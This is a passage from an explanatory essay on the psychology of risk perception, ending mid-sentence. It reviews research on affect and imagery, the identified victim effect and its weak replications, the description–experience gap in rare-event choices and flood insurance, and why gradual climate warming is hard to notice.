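Slovic and his collaborators measure such associations by asking people what a phrase brings to mind and then having them rate each image as good or bad. The ratings correlate strongly with what people say they would do, such as whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their state. Anthony Leiserowitz used this method in the early 2000s to study what Americans associated with global warming. The most common image was melting ice, which people felt bad about but few lived near. Almost no one mentioned illness or death.

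These results fit the third premise, but the correlation between images and attitudes does not prove that the images come first. People who already oppose climate policy may produce milder images because they oppose it. The images are also about twenty years old, and people today may have different ones. In another study, Leiserowitz found that people who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film about abrupt climate change, were more worried about global warming and more willing to act than people who had not. Weber's argument predicts this, but people who choose to watch a film about climate change may be more concerned to begin with.

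Over the past twenty years, more people have also experienced extreme weather directly, including Europe's deadly heat in the summer of 2025. Weber expected people to learn extremely effectively from such experience, though possibly too late. She added that they would learn from a disaster only if they connected it to global warming. The evidence for her prediction is mixed so far. Americans' worry about global warming is near its record high, but voters still rank the issue low among their priorities.

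Supporters of the theory could reply that survey answers about worry do not measure fear. Some people who tell a pollster they are "very worried" may be reporting an opinion about how serious the problem is, without feeling afraid. Loewenstein and colleagues recommend that researchers take physiological measurements as well as asking people how they feel. Without such measurements, the theory is difficult to disprove, because its supporters can dismiss any amount of reported worry as the wrong kind.

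### Nuclear power, radon and traffic

Most groups of lay people have rated nuclear power as very risky, even though radiation is invisible and odourless. This suggests that people can fear a danger without seeing, hearing or smelling it.

Weber's account can explain the fear of nuclear power through association. Nuclear accidents combine possible catastrophe with a lack of control, and people can picture a reactor exploding without being able to sense radiation. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, supports this explanation. It is as hard to detect as the radiation from a power station, but Loewenstein and colleagues list it with global warming as a risk that people may fear too little to make sacrifices to reduce it. As with X-rays, invisible radiation alone does not frighten people. People may fear radon less because it evokes different images from nuclear power,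 but the two also differ in other ways, including who is to blame if something goes wrong.

Evolution is a weaker explanation for why some hazards cause little fear. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people feel little fear of cars because evolution did not prepare them to, but it did not prepare them to fear nuclear reactors either. If people can learn to dread a reactor from stories and pictures, a hazard's newness does not prevent fear of it, and this must also apply to global warming.

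Traffic is the opposite case. People see and hear cars every day, many have seen a crash, and the victims have names and families, yet few drivers are afraid when they start the engine. One likely reason is that almost every journey ends safely, so experience reassures drivers just as it reassures doctors about vaccines. Drivers also feel in control, and they want to get to work.

Personal experience therefore produces worry only when it is bad and people remember it that way. More direct contact with a warmer climate could make people either more or less afraid. A family that loses its home in a flood will probably worry about another flood, but a family that gets through ten hot summers unharmed may conclude that heat isn't dangerous.

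## Statistical deaths and identified victims

Most people never knowingly meet a victim of a slow hazard such as air pollution and hear only about the number of deaths. By contrast, when 18-month-old Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas in 1987, strangers sent more than $700,000. Some psychologists think cases like hers show that one person in danger can move people more than a large death toll. If so, statistical hazards might cause little alarm even when everyone knows how deadly they are.

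### Who the victims are and how many there are

The identified victim effect is people's tendency to help a specific person more than an unspecified one or people described by statistics. It can occur even when helpers don't know the person's name or face. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports a study of an appeal for money to build a house for a needy family. People gave more when told that the charity had already chosen the family than when told that it had yet to choose, although neither group learned who the family was.

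The other claims are about how people's response changes with the number of victims. Insensitivity to scope means people respond about equally to small and large numbers. Diminishing sensitivity means each extra life matters to them, but less than the one before. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues call this "psychophysical numbing" in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, by analogy with how a lamp brightens a lit room less noticeably than a dark one. Compassion fade means the total response falls as the number rises, as when eight sick children get less help than one. "Psychic numbing" is a looser name for the loss of feeling as numbers grow.

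The formula V = N^β can represent all three patterns. N is the number of victims, V is the strength of the response, and β sets the shape of the curve. The values of β below are only illustrations.

| Pattern | β | 1 victim | 16 victims | 10,000 victims | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every life counts equally | 1 | 1 | 16 | 10,000 | Straight line upwards |
| Diminishing sensitivity | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 100 | Rises, then flattens |
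| Insensitivity to scope | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
| Compassion fade | −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Falls, fastest at the start |

Under diminishing sensitivity, the first death adds 1 to the response and the 88th adds only about 0.05, but 10,000 deaths still move people a hundred times as much as one. Slovic's article on public apathy towards genocide, *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2023, first published in 2007), points out that this curve cannot explain why people ignore enormous losses, because the response to the early deaths should be strong and should last. Only compassion fade implies that one victim moves people more than 10,000 do. The table omits the identified victim effect because that effect can occur when the number of victims stays the same.

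### Rokia and the statistics

The best-known experiments are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). Experimenters paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 in one-dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than 3 million children.

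In an experiment with 159 people, those who read only about Rokia gave an average of $2.38, and those who read only the statistics gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story lowered the average donation by 95 cents.

Another experiment, with 121 people, tested whether learning about the effect would remove it. Half of the participants first read that people tend to react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Those who didn't read this gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the statistical victims. Those who did gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson narrowed the gap mainly by reducing donations to Rokia.

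Small and colleagues argue that Rokia evokes sympathy, which deliberate thought can suppress, while statistics evoke little sympathy to begin with. To test this, they had some people solve arithmetic problems before reading the letter, and had others first describe their feelings about words such as "baby". People who had done arithmetic gave Rokia an average of $1.19, and those who had described their feelings gave her $2.34. Donations for the statistical victims did not differ significantly between the two groups.

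The evidence that feelings caused the gap is weaker than it looks. In the experiment with the lesson, participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and these ratings did not differ significantly between those who read about Rokia and those who read the statistics. Feelings did predict donations better among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55, versus 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups).

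Donors may also have thought that $5 would help one girl but make almost no difference to 3 million children. They could have thought this even if they felt equal sympathy for both. However, this does not easily explain why doing a few arithmetic problems would reduce donations to Rokia.

The letters also differed in several ways at once. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that Rokia's letter had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help her. The statistics came as bullet points, with no picture or explanation, and covered adults as well as children. Any of these differences could have affected donations.

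### How much of the effect remains

Later research suggests that the effect is far smaller than these donations imply, and it may not exist as a general tendency. In a meta-analysis of 41 results, Lee and Feeley (2016) found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in help. The effect was more reliable when an appeal, like Rokia's letter, asked for money and showed a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need.

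Even the correlation of 0.05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data and found moderate evidence of this bias. After allowing for it, they estimated the correlation at 0.002.

Maier and colleagues also preregistered and ran their own version of the Rokia research, publishing their plan before collecting data. In Small and colleagues' experiment with the lesson, whether people read about Rokia or the statistics accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations, after setting aside the lesson's own effects. Maier and colleagues' estimate was 0.0%, with a 95% confidence interval extending up to 0.3%.

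Small and colleagues' participants gave away dollar bills they had just earned, while many later participants only said what they would give. This difference could defend the original result if people behave differently with real money, but using real money does not reliably bring the effect back. Hart and colleagues cite a study by Lesner and Rasmussen of donation requests sent by post, which found no difference between letters about an identifiable victim and letters with statistics.

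Appeals like Rokia's may well have a small effect. People remember Jessica McClure because she attracted so much attention, so her case adds little to the evidence. Many other children were in danger in 1987, and most presumably received nothing from strangers.

### One woman, five women or millions

Hart and colleagues also tested how much the number of victims matters. They showed 924 Americans an appeal from a fictional charity for women living in poverty. The appeal described a single mother called Ruth, five named women, millions of women, or millions of women together with Ruth. Half of the appeals were about the United States and half about Kenya. Participants had a chance of winning $50 and said how much of it they would donate if they won.

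Participants offered $12.83 on average, and the number of women made no significant difference to the amount, their feelings, their willingness to volunteer or their support for government help. They did support government help more when the women were American. A second experiment, with 1,085 people, used a text close to Rokia's and kept the wording the same for one girl and for many, and again the number made no significant difference.

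The donations may have been quite reasonable, even though they look like insensitivity to scope. Nobody can give a million times more of a $50 prize because a million times more women need help. A $10 donation buys roughly the same amount of food whether five women are hungry or 5 million are, and a sensible donor might care mainly about how many women the donation would help, rather than how many need help. Support for policy seems a fairer test because government budgets are larger. But participants rated much the same policies whichever appeal they had read, so they had little reason to support them more after reading about millions.

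People do care about the number of victims when they can compare groups. Kogut and Ritov asked Israelis to help pay for a treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight, at the same total cost. The single child received far more. But when people had to choose between one of the children and the other seven, 69% chose the seven. Most could see that seven lives matter more than one, but people apparently did not use that judgment when they saw only one appeal.

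The larger donations to the single child would be an example of compassion fade, for which there is also evidence from other studies. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) found signs that compassion may begin to fall with the second child. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples totalling 13,259 people, concluded that larger groups of victims receive less help. However, when other researchers repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans, who imagined donating up to $5, neither the number of children nor identifying them made a difference. If journals have favoured positive results here too, the meta-analysis will overstate the effect.

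Some research suggests that people look at proportions when they have trouble judging a number of lives. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk, and 100,000 when 290,000 were. In another study that Slovic describes, students gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives than to one that would save 150 lives. Most people know that 98% is nearly all, but have no obvious scale for judging whether 150 lives is a lot.

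The evidence that people respond little to the number of victims is therefore stronger than the evidence that their compassion falls as the number rises, although both findings come mostly from studies of small donations and hypothetical choices. If people respond to hazards in the same way, doubling the estimated deaths from air pollution would barely change how they feel about it.

### From charity to hazards

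Giving to a victim is different from fearing a danger to oneself, because donors feel sympathy for someone else and usually know that they are not in danger. Other parents could learn almost nothing from Jessica McClure's fall about how likely their own children were to fall into a well.

The size of the population also affects how people judge their own risk. Small and Loewenstein contrast a disease that kills 100 people out of a group of 100 with one that kills 100 people across a whole country. Someone who values all lives equally should find the two equally bad, but someone worried about their own survival should find the first worse, because it means certain death for everyone in the group, while the second carries a risk of 1 in 3 million in a country of 300 million. Attention to proportions may be a mistake when people decide whom to help, but it is essential when they judge their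 own danger. WHO's estimate of 6.6 million deaths from air pollution works out at about 1 in 1,200 people worldwide each year, and a person unmoved by the death toll may be thinking about that proportion instead. Statistics can still frighten people without an identified victim, as the seizure rate did in Weber's vaccine example.

Public concern about a hazard is more like charity when people worry about others, as a healthy voter might when she supports a clean air law. But the studies that Hart and colleagues review tend to contradict the idea that statistics weaken support for policies. Iyengar found that Americans supported welfare more after seeing information about poverty nationwide than after a story about one poor person. A story may lead people to blame its subject. Dickert and colleagues (2016) note in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* that identifying victims can reduce help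 when people hold them responsible for their situation. This could matter for hazards such as smoking and dangerous driving.

In an earlier experiment by Hart, people who read that climate change threatened many polar bears supported climate policy more than people who read about one bear, but they were no more willing to take steps such as installing efficient lighting at home. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no effect on policy support. Some people may still respond less to larger numbers. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found this pattern only among people who were not environmentalists.

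Stronger feelings may also not lead to more action. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) found in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* that identifying a child could raise emotion without raising the amount people were willing to donate. In one experiment, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer evoked more emotion than a description of a hospital's work, but people who read the letter were willing to give less.

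Few direct tests use a hazard that threatens the participants themselves. Byrd and Białek ran two during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 998 people in total (*Your health vs. my liberty*, 2021). They paired public health advice with either individual victims or graphs about "flattening the curve", then measured compliance. Individual victims increased compliance in only one experiment, and the effect was undetectable once Byrd and Białek controlled for other factors. Even a clear effect would have been hard to interpret, because people may keep their distance to protect others as well as themselves. Messages that referred to flu instead of COVID-19 reduced compliance indirectly, by making the pandemic seem less threatening. In both experiments, people's moral beliefs predicted compliance better than the messages did.

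## Rare disasters learned from description or from experience

People learn about hazards from leaflets, news reports and official estimates, and from living with them. The two sources can leave people with different views of the same danger, as with the parents and doctors in Weber's vaccine example. The difference matters most for rare disasters, because most people at risk of one never see it happen.

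In a decision from description, a person is told the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in a leaflet about a medicine. In a decision from experience, the person knows only the outcomes they have encountered so far. People often choose differently in the two cases even when the odds are identical, and psychologists call this the description–experience gap.

### Six choices between two buttons

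Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared the two kinds of decision with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. Half of the students read descriptions of two options. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and had to find out what each one did by clicking. Each click drew one outcome at random and cost nothing. Students could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for real money, at 2 cents a point.

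Each student worked on three of the six problems, so every percentage in the table comes from 25 people. Option A has the higher average payoff in each problem.

| Option A | Option B | Rare outcome | Chose A from description | Chose A from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing with A | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
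| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing with B | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem except the choice between winning 4 and winning 3 at similar odds. In all six problems, the rare outcome had less influence on students who had sampled than on those who had read the odds.

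Choosing between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 resembles deciding whether to buy insurance, with the sure loss as the premium and the loss of 32 as the disaster. The premium is slightly less than the average loss without insurance, which is 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points. The sure loss was chosen by 64% of students who read the odds, but only 28% of those who learned by clicking.

Much of this difference depended on what the students happened to see. Twelve of the 25 who sampled saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, seven (54%) paid the premium. That is fairly close to the 64% among students who read the odds, though the groups are very small.

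### How a rare disaster stays out of sight

If an event has probability p on each draw, the chance of never seeing it in n independent draws is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Students typically drew about seven times from each button. An outcome with a 10% chance per draw has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never appearing in seven draws. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, as many as 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32.

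Living through a year is like taking one draw. A hazard with a 1% chance of striking each year has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of not striking for 30 years, about the length of a mortgage, and a 45% chance of not striking for 80 years. Doctors have far larger samples, but the side effects of vaccines are also far rarer. If a vaccine causes a seizure in 1 child in 14,000, a doctor who has vaccinated 3,000 children has about an 81% chance of never having seen one.

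Samples like these are accurate on average but mislead most people. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each press a button 20 times, with a 10% chance of a particular outcome on each press. About 285 of them will see the outcome twice, the expected number, while 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never. This imbalance between seeing an event too rarely and too often grows as the event becomes rarer, and the few people who do see a very rare event will tend to overestimate its probability. For example, one flood in 30 years suggests a yearly risk of about 3%, even if the true risk is 1%.

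In the experiment, some people in the group drew lucky samples and others drew unlucky ones. But a flood hits a whole town at once, so most residents may underestimate the risk for decades and then overestimate it together.

### Small samples, recency and display

Small samples are one of several possible causes of the gap. Another is recency, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight than earlier ones. A rare event has probably not happened lately, so it would have too little influence even on someone who had seen it occur at its true rate. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half to compare how well the average payoffs in each half predicted the final choice. The later half predicted 75% of choices and the earlier half 59%.

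How information is displayed could also matter. A written description of the insurance gamble mentions the loss of 32 and the chance of losing nothing once each, so the loss takes up half the description. Someone who clicks the button sees "nothing" about nine times for every loss. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) discusses a "mere-presentation effect", in which simply putting an event into words or pictures increases its psychological impact.

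People who sample also never know the exact odds. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) tests sensitivity to this uncertainty as one of four causes. But a dislike of unknown odds cannot explain the insurance problem, because it should have put students off the gamble, and 72% of those who sampled took it.

Researchers have argued for years about how much of the gap comes from small samples alone. Fox and Hadar (2006) proposed that people see rare events too seldom, which would make the gap more statistical than psychological. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that small samples are not the whole cause. If they were, a person with a long enough memory of floods should treat the risk as seriously as someone who has read the odds.

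The best evidence is *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which covers more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. It found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the definition. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe, as in the insurance problem, and about 7.5 when both were risky. So the gap is real, but usually much smaller than the 36 points in the original experiment.

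Wulff and colleagues could rank the causes but not give each one a percentage of the gap. Their main conclusions were:

| Possible cause | What the meta-analysis found |
|---|---|
| Small samples | The largest cause. In 36% of trials where people decided how much to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome. |
| Recency | Present only when people chose for themselves when to stop sampling. |
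| Different weighting of the same odds | Some evidence of a difference when one option was safe, but little when both were risky. |

Small samples are not the only cause of the gap. Wulff and colleagues looked at trials in which people had seen outcomes at close to their true rates, and still found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data. In studies designed to reduce or remove sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 times, the gap still averaged 14.8 points. Subtracting that from 20 would not give the share due to small samples, because the studies used different problems and some of their methods changed the task in other ways.

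The recency result makes the experiments harder to apply to disasters. Wulff and colleagues suspect that recency arises because people stop sampling soon after a striking outcome, not because they forget earlier ones. People can't choose when to stop experiencing weather, so recency in these experiments is weak evidence that they forget old floods.

People who sample also seem to respond sensibly to what they have seen. They picked the option with the better average in their own sample 89% of the time when they had missed an outcome, and 66% of the time when they had seen them all. People who read descriptions picked the option with the better average only 55% of the time. But the sampled options tended to look further apart, which made the choice easier. A homeowner who ignores flood risk after 30 dry years may be reasoning quite well from her own experience, but 30 years is too short a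 time to learn much about floods.

### Why people also overweight small probabilities

These results seem to contradict the famous finding that people give small probabilities too much weight. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between risks. Overweighting small probabilities helps explain why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy, since each involves a small chance of a large gain or loss. It also fits the experiment in which people overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20.

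The conflict disappears once we consider how people learned the odds. People overweight small probabilities when they choose between gambles that have been described to them, and psychologists had studied almost no other kind. Weber and two colleagues reviewed research on choices between a sure thing and a risk with the same average payoff. In all 226 choices they found, participants had read or seen the odds.

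In experiments that Weber summarises, people chose between $9 for sure and a 90% chance of $10. Both are worth $9 on average. When pie charts showed the odds, 72% took the sure $9. When people learned the odds by turning over cards, only 24% did, apparently because the 10% chance of getting nothing hardly influenced them.

"Weight" here describes how people choose, not necessarily what they believe. Someone who takes the gamble may accurately estimate how often it fails. Still, a hazard's rarity is not enough to predict whether people will take it too seriously or not seriously enough. The same parents may give too much weight to a rare seizure they read about and too little to the chance of a flood where they have lived for years.

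### Flood insurance and the availability heuristic

American homeowners can learn about flood risk from official maps and from their own experience of floods. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that flood insurance purchases jump in the year after a flood and then steadily fall back. If homeowners relied on the maps and on long historical records, one more flood should barely change how many of them buy insurance.

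Gallagher used records of all policies sold under the federal flood insurance programme and of 18 years of floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. In flooded communities, the share of homeowners with insurance rose by as much as 9%. Nine years after the flood, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When a second flood struck the same community, purchases rose and fell in the same way.

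Neither prices nor legal requirements explain the jump in insurance purchases after a flood. The government sets premiums for broad flood zones across the whole country, so a flood does not make insurance more expensive for the homes it hits, and about 97% of policyholders buy by choice. Gallagher also simulated homeowners who took 50 years of flood history into account, and they did not react this way.

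Tversky and Kahneman proposed a well-known explanation, the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It goes wrong when examples come to mind for another reason, such as recent news coverage of a disaster.

Availability is easy to confuse with the effect of small samples. Availability concerns which events come to mind among those a person has seen or heard about. Small samples can mislead even someone with a perfect memory. A woman who has never seen a flood may remember all of her 30 years in a house and still underestimate the risk. Availability also differs from the affect heuristic, which concerns feelings rather than memories.

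Television provides some of the best evidence for availability. Communities that were not flooded also bought more insurance if they shared a local television market with places that were. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted six years. It did not depend on how far away the flood was, or on whether the two places had similar flood histories. If people had been using the news to learn about their own risk, they should have responded more to floods in places like their own.

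The later fall in purchases is harder to interpret, because Gallagher could not follow individual homeowners. People may forget the flood, or they may move away and sell to newcomers who never saw it. Purchases returned to normal faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, and a model based on migration rates could reproduce the decline without any forgetting. The time over which events occur may also matter. Gallagher contrasts floods, which people have to remember over several decades, with a group of cancer cases that occurred within three years. People's responses to the cancer cases were consistent with the use of all available information.

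Weber argues that people worry too little about rare events most of the time and too much just after one occurs. The flood data match the timing of this pattern but do not show that homeowners overreact after a flood. Researchers usually think that too few people have flood insurance. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States are uninsured. If 30 homes in 100 had insurance before a flood, a 9% rise would bring the number to about 33 and leave 67 uninsured. Some of the uninsured owners may have good reasons, though, because most premiums are 30% to 40% above the damage that the programme expects to pay for.

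### Carbon taxes in the laboratory

Dutt and Gonzalez, in *Climate Risk Communication*, tested whether the gap also appears in gambles about climate change. They gave 87 people at Carnegie Mellon University eight choices between paying a carbon tax now and risking a larger one later. Participants had $5 in an imaginary bank account. They could pay $6 immediately, for a net cost of $1, or wait 10 or 60 years while the $5 earned interest. If they waited, they had a 20% or 80% chance of having to pay $18 or $36.

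One group read these details. The other sampled them by clicking buttons and waiting one second for each simulated year. If people who sample give rare events less weight, they should have taken more risks when the larger tax was unlikely. The difference was tiny. When the tax had a 20% chance, people who sampled made the risky choice 71% of the time, compared with 68% for people who read the odds.

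This is weak support for the theory, but the average includes one problem that tests it better than the others. In three of the four problems with a 20% chance of the tax, waiting would have made participants money on average, so it was a sensible choice whatever they thought of the odds. The exception was a 20% chance of paying $36 in 10 years. The account would have grown to $6.09 and the average tax was $7.20, so waiting cost $1.11 on average, close to the $1 cost of paying now. In that problem, 66% of people who sampled took the risk, compared with 42% of those who read the odds. This is only one comparison, but the problem is the one most like the insurance problem, and the gap was in the same direction.

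People who sampled drew from each button a median of only one or two times. They were also much less sensitive to the size and timing of the possible tax than people who read a description. Raising the tax from $18 to $36 cut risky choices from 66% to 42% among people who read the details, but only from 54% to 51% among those who sampled. Moving the tax from 10 to 60 years away clearly increased risky choices among readers but not among samplers.

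Dutt and Gonzalez treat films and video games as ways to give people experience of climate change. But their effect should depend on how often the disaster happens in them. A disaster film shows a catastrophe every time, so viewers get a sample in which a rare event is certain. A realistic simulation of a rare disaster might have the opposite effect, because most people who played it a few times would see nothing go wrong.

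### When people have both warnings and experience

In most of these experiments, people either read the odds or sample them. Outside the laboratory they usually do some of both, and their experience can change how they respond to a warning. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests and six nuclear tests between 1984 and March 2020. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that South Koreans have become calm about missile launches because they have lived through decades of them without an attack. Yet South Korea responded quickly to COVID-19, which many observers attribute to its experience with MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015.

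The missile tests show how repeated warnings can reassure people, because they remember each alert that came to nothing. Everyday use of AI might similarly make people less alarmed by warnings of its dangers. But South Koreans may also be calm because they correctly recognise a launch into the sea as a test.

*Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?* (2025) reports two experiments in which some participants chose between an option they had read about and one they had sampled. Their choice resembles that of a parent who has read about a vaccine's side effects but knows the disease from experience. It is less like that of someone in a flood zone, who has both an official estimate and 30 dry years of experience with the same hazard. Wulff and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often choose best when they have both a description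 and experience, so a warning may still influence people even when nothing has gone wrong yet.

People cannot learn from experience how likely a catastrophe that would end their society is. They can look back only over years that their society survived, so their record would contain no such catastrophe however high the risk had been. They have to rely on descriptions, which, as Hertwig and Wulff point out, can cover events that nobody will ever experience.

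The experiments do not show how people will respond to a description of a possible catastrophe. People who treat it like a written gamble will probably give a small probability too much weight, but they may give it almost none if they treat their society's survival so far as a sample. Participants in the experiments also had little reason to doubt the odds they read, while a person who hears an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe has no record to check it against.

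Experience can mislead people even about recurring hazards if the odds are changing. The buttons in these experiments kept the same odds, and Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk stayed constant from 1958 to 2007. As the climate warms, even people who remember a long history of floods accurately may underestimate the next decade's risk unless they also notice the trend.

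## Why gradual change is hard to notice

People misjudge the risk of a rare flood because they may live through decades without one. Gradual warming affects every year, but by so little that ordinary ups and downs in the weather hide it. People can learn about a constant flood risk by counting floods, but to see a slow trend they have to remember what earlier years were like and compare them with recent ones. Their idea of normal weather may also change as the climate does.

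### A small trend in variable weather

Statisticians call the change they are looking for the signal, and the unrelated variation around it the noise. As an illustration, imagine a town that warms by 0.2°C a decade. The average temperature of a single year varies around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.8°C. If a resident compares two years, the chance that the later one is warmer is:

P = Φ(W / (s√2))

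W is the warming between the two years, s is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. The formula includes √2 because both years vary. For two years a decade apart, P is about 57%, so a resident who remembered both years perfectly would find the later one cooler 43% of the time. The table shows how P rises with a longer gap, and with ten-year averages instead of single years.

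| Gap | Warming | Chance that the later year is warmer | Chance that the later ten-year average is warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.2°C | 57% | 71% |
| 30 years | 0.6°C | 70% | 95% |
| 50 years | 1.0°C | 81% | over 99% |

Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a climate scientist with good records can be sure of a trend that residents have trouble seeing. Residents experience days and weeks, which vary much more than whole years, and few of them keep ten-year averages in their heads.

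Weber and Stern (2011), in *Public Understanding of Climate Change in the United States*, judged it virtually impossible to detect climate change from personal experience in most of the country. They added that changes in extreme events take especially long to detect. The signal has grown since then, but the problem with rare events is easy to illustrate. If the yearly chance of a severe storm doubles from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25, a person still has a 44% chance of seeing no such storm in the next 20 years, compared with 67% if the odds had not changed. Twenty years without a storm would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the risk had doubled.

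People do notice unusual seasons, but trends are harder to notice. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviews 73 papers on weather and opinion. In studies it includes from Oklahoma and Norway, residents' impressions of recent seasons broadly matched the measurements. In a Florida study, however, residents' impressions of how temperatures had changed over five years were unrelated to the actual changes. Weber and Stern cite earlier surveys in which people in Alaska and Florida were more concerned because of their exposure to a changing climate. If the later Florida study is right, Floridians' concern probably did not come from noticing a rise in temperature.

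People can also judge the long-term trend by today's weather. In an experiment by Druckman and Shafranek that Howe and colleagues summarise, people surveyed on warmer days were more likely to believe in global warming and worry about it. This link disappeared when the researchers first prompted participants to think about temperatures over a long period. A cold spell could presumably mislead people in the same way, and Weber and Stern suggest that a relatively cool 2008 may have contributed to a fall in American concern over the following year.

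### How normal weather changes

Random variation can hide a gradual trend even from someone with a perfect memory. People also compare the present with recent conditions, so they lose sight of how much has changed since earlier ones. Ecologists have used this idea, called a shifting baseline, to explain why people accept shrinking fish stocks and the loss of wildlife.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) estimated how quickly this happens with weather. The researchers collected 2.18 billion posts by Twitter users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those containing weather words. They then compared each county's weekly temperatures with its average for the same week in 1981 to 1990. Some places and seasons had warmed since then and others had cooled,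 so the researchers could test whether people commented less on unusual temperatures after several years of them.

People commented more about the weather when cold weeks were colder than usual and when hot, humid weeks were hotter than usual. But after about five consecutive years of the same unusual cold, they no longer found it worth remarking on. Comments about unusual heat declined even faster, though that estimate was less precise. The pattern suggested that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

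Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. Apparently, the weather still bothered people just as much after they got used to it.

With a baseline this short, steady warming never looks large. If the town warms by 0.2°C a decade, the average temperature from two to eight years ago is always about 0.1°C below the present, even after the town has warmed by 2°C over a century. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections for a very-high-emissions scenario. Temperatures rose far above the 1981 to 2010 average over the century, but stayed only slightly above what people would have come to expect. On average, 26%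 of years were cooler than expected.

That leaves 74% of years warmer than expected, so an attentive person might still suspect a trend. But the projection averages temperatures across the continental United States, and one town's weather varies more.

Twitter posts also measure what people find worth saying, which is closer to salience than to belief. A man may stop posting about hot summers because his friends are bored of the subject, but still tell a pollster that summers are hotter than when he was a boy. Moore and colleagues estimate that media organisations wrote less than 5% of the posts, but news coverage could have prompted some of the rest. Their results cover ordinary temperatures, and the researchers suggest that people may find floods, storms and wildfires harder to get used to.

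### Lakes that stop freezing

Gradual change may be easier to notice when it crosses a threshold. Lake Champlain in Vermont used to freeze every winter, but according to Science News' *Why we fail to notice climate change*, it recently froze for the first time in seven years. Residents don't need to measure or remember temperatures to notice that they can no longer skate.

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether yes-or-no data of this kind make warming seem more serious. They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and skating on the local lake. Half then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs. Participants rated how much climate change had affected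 the town from 1 to 10.

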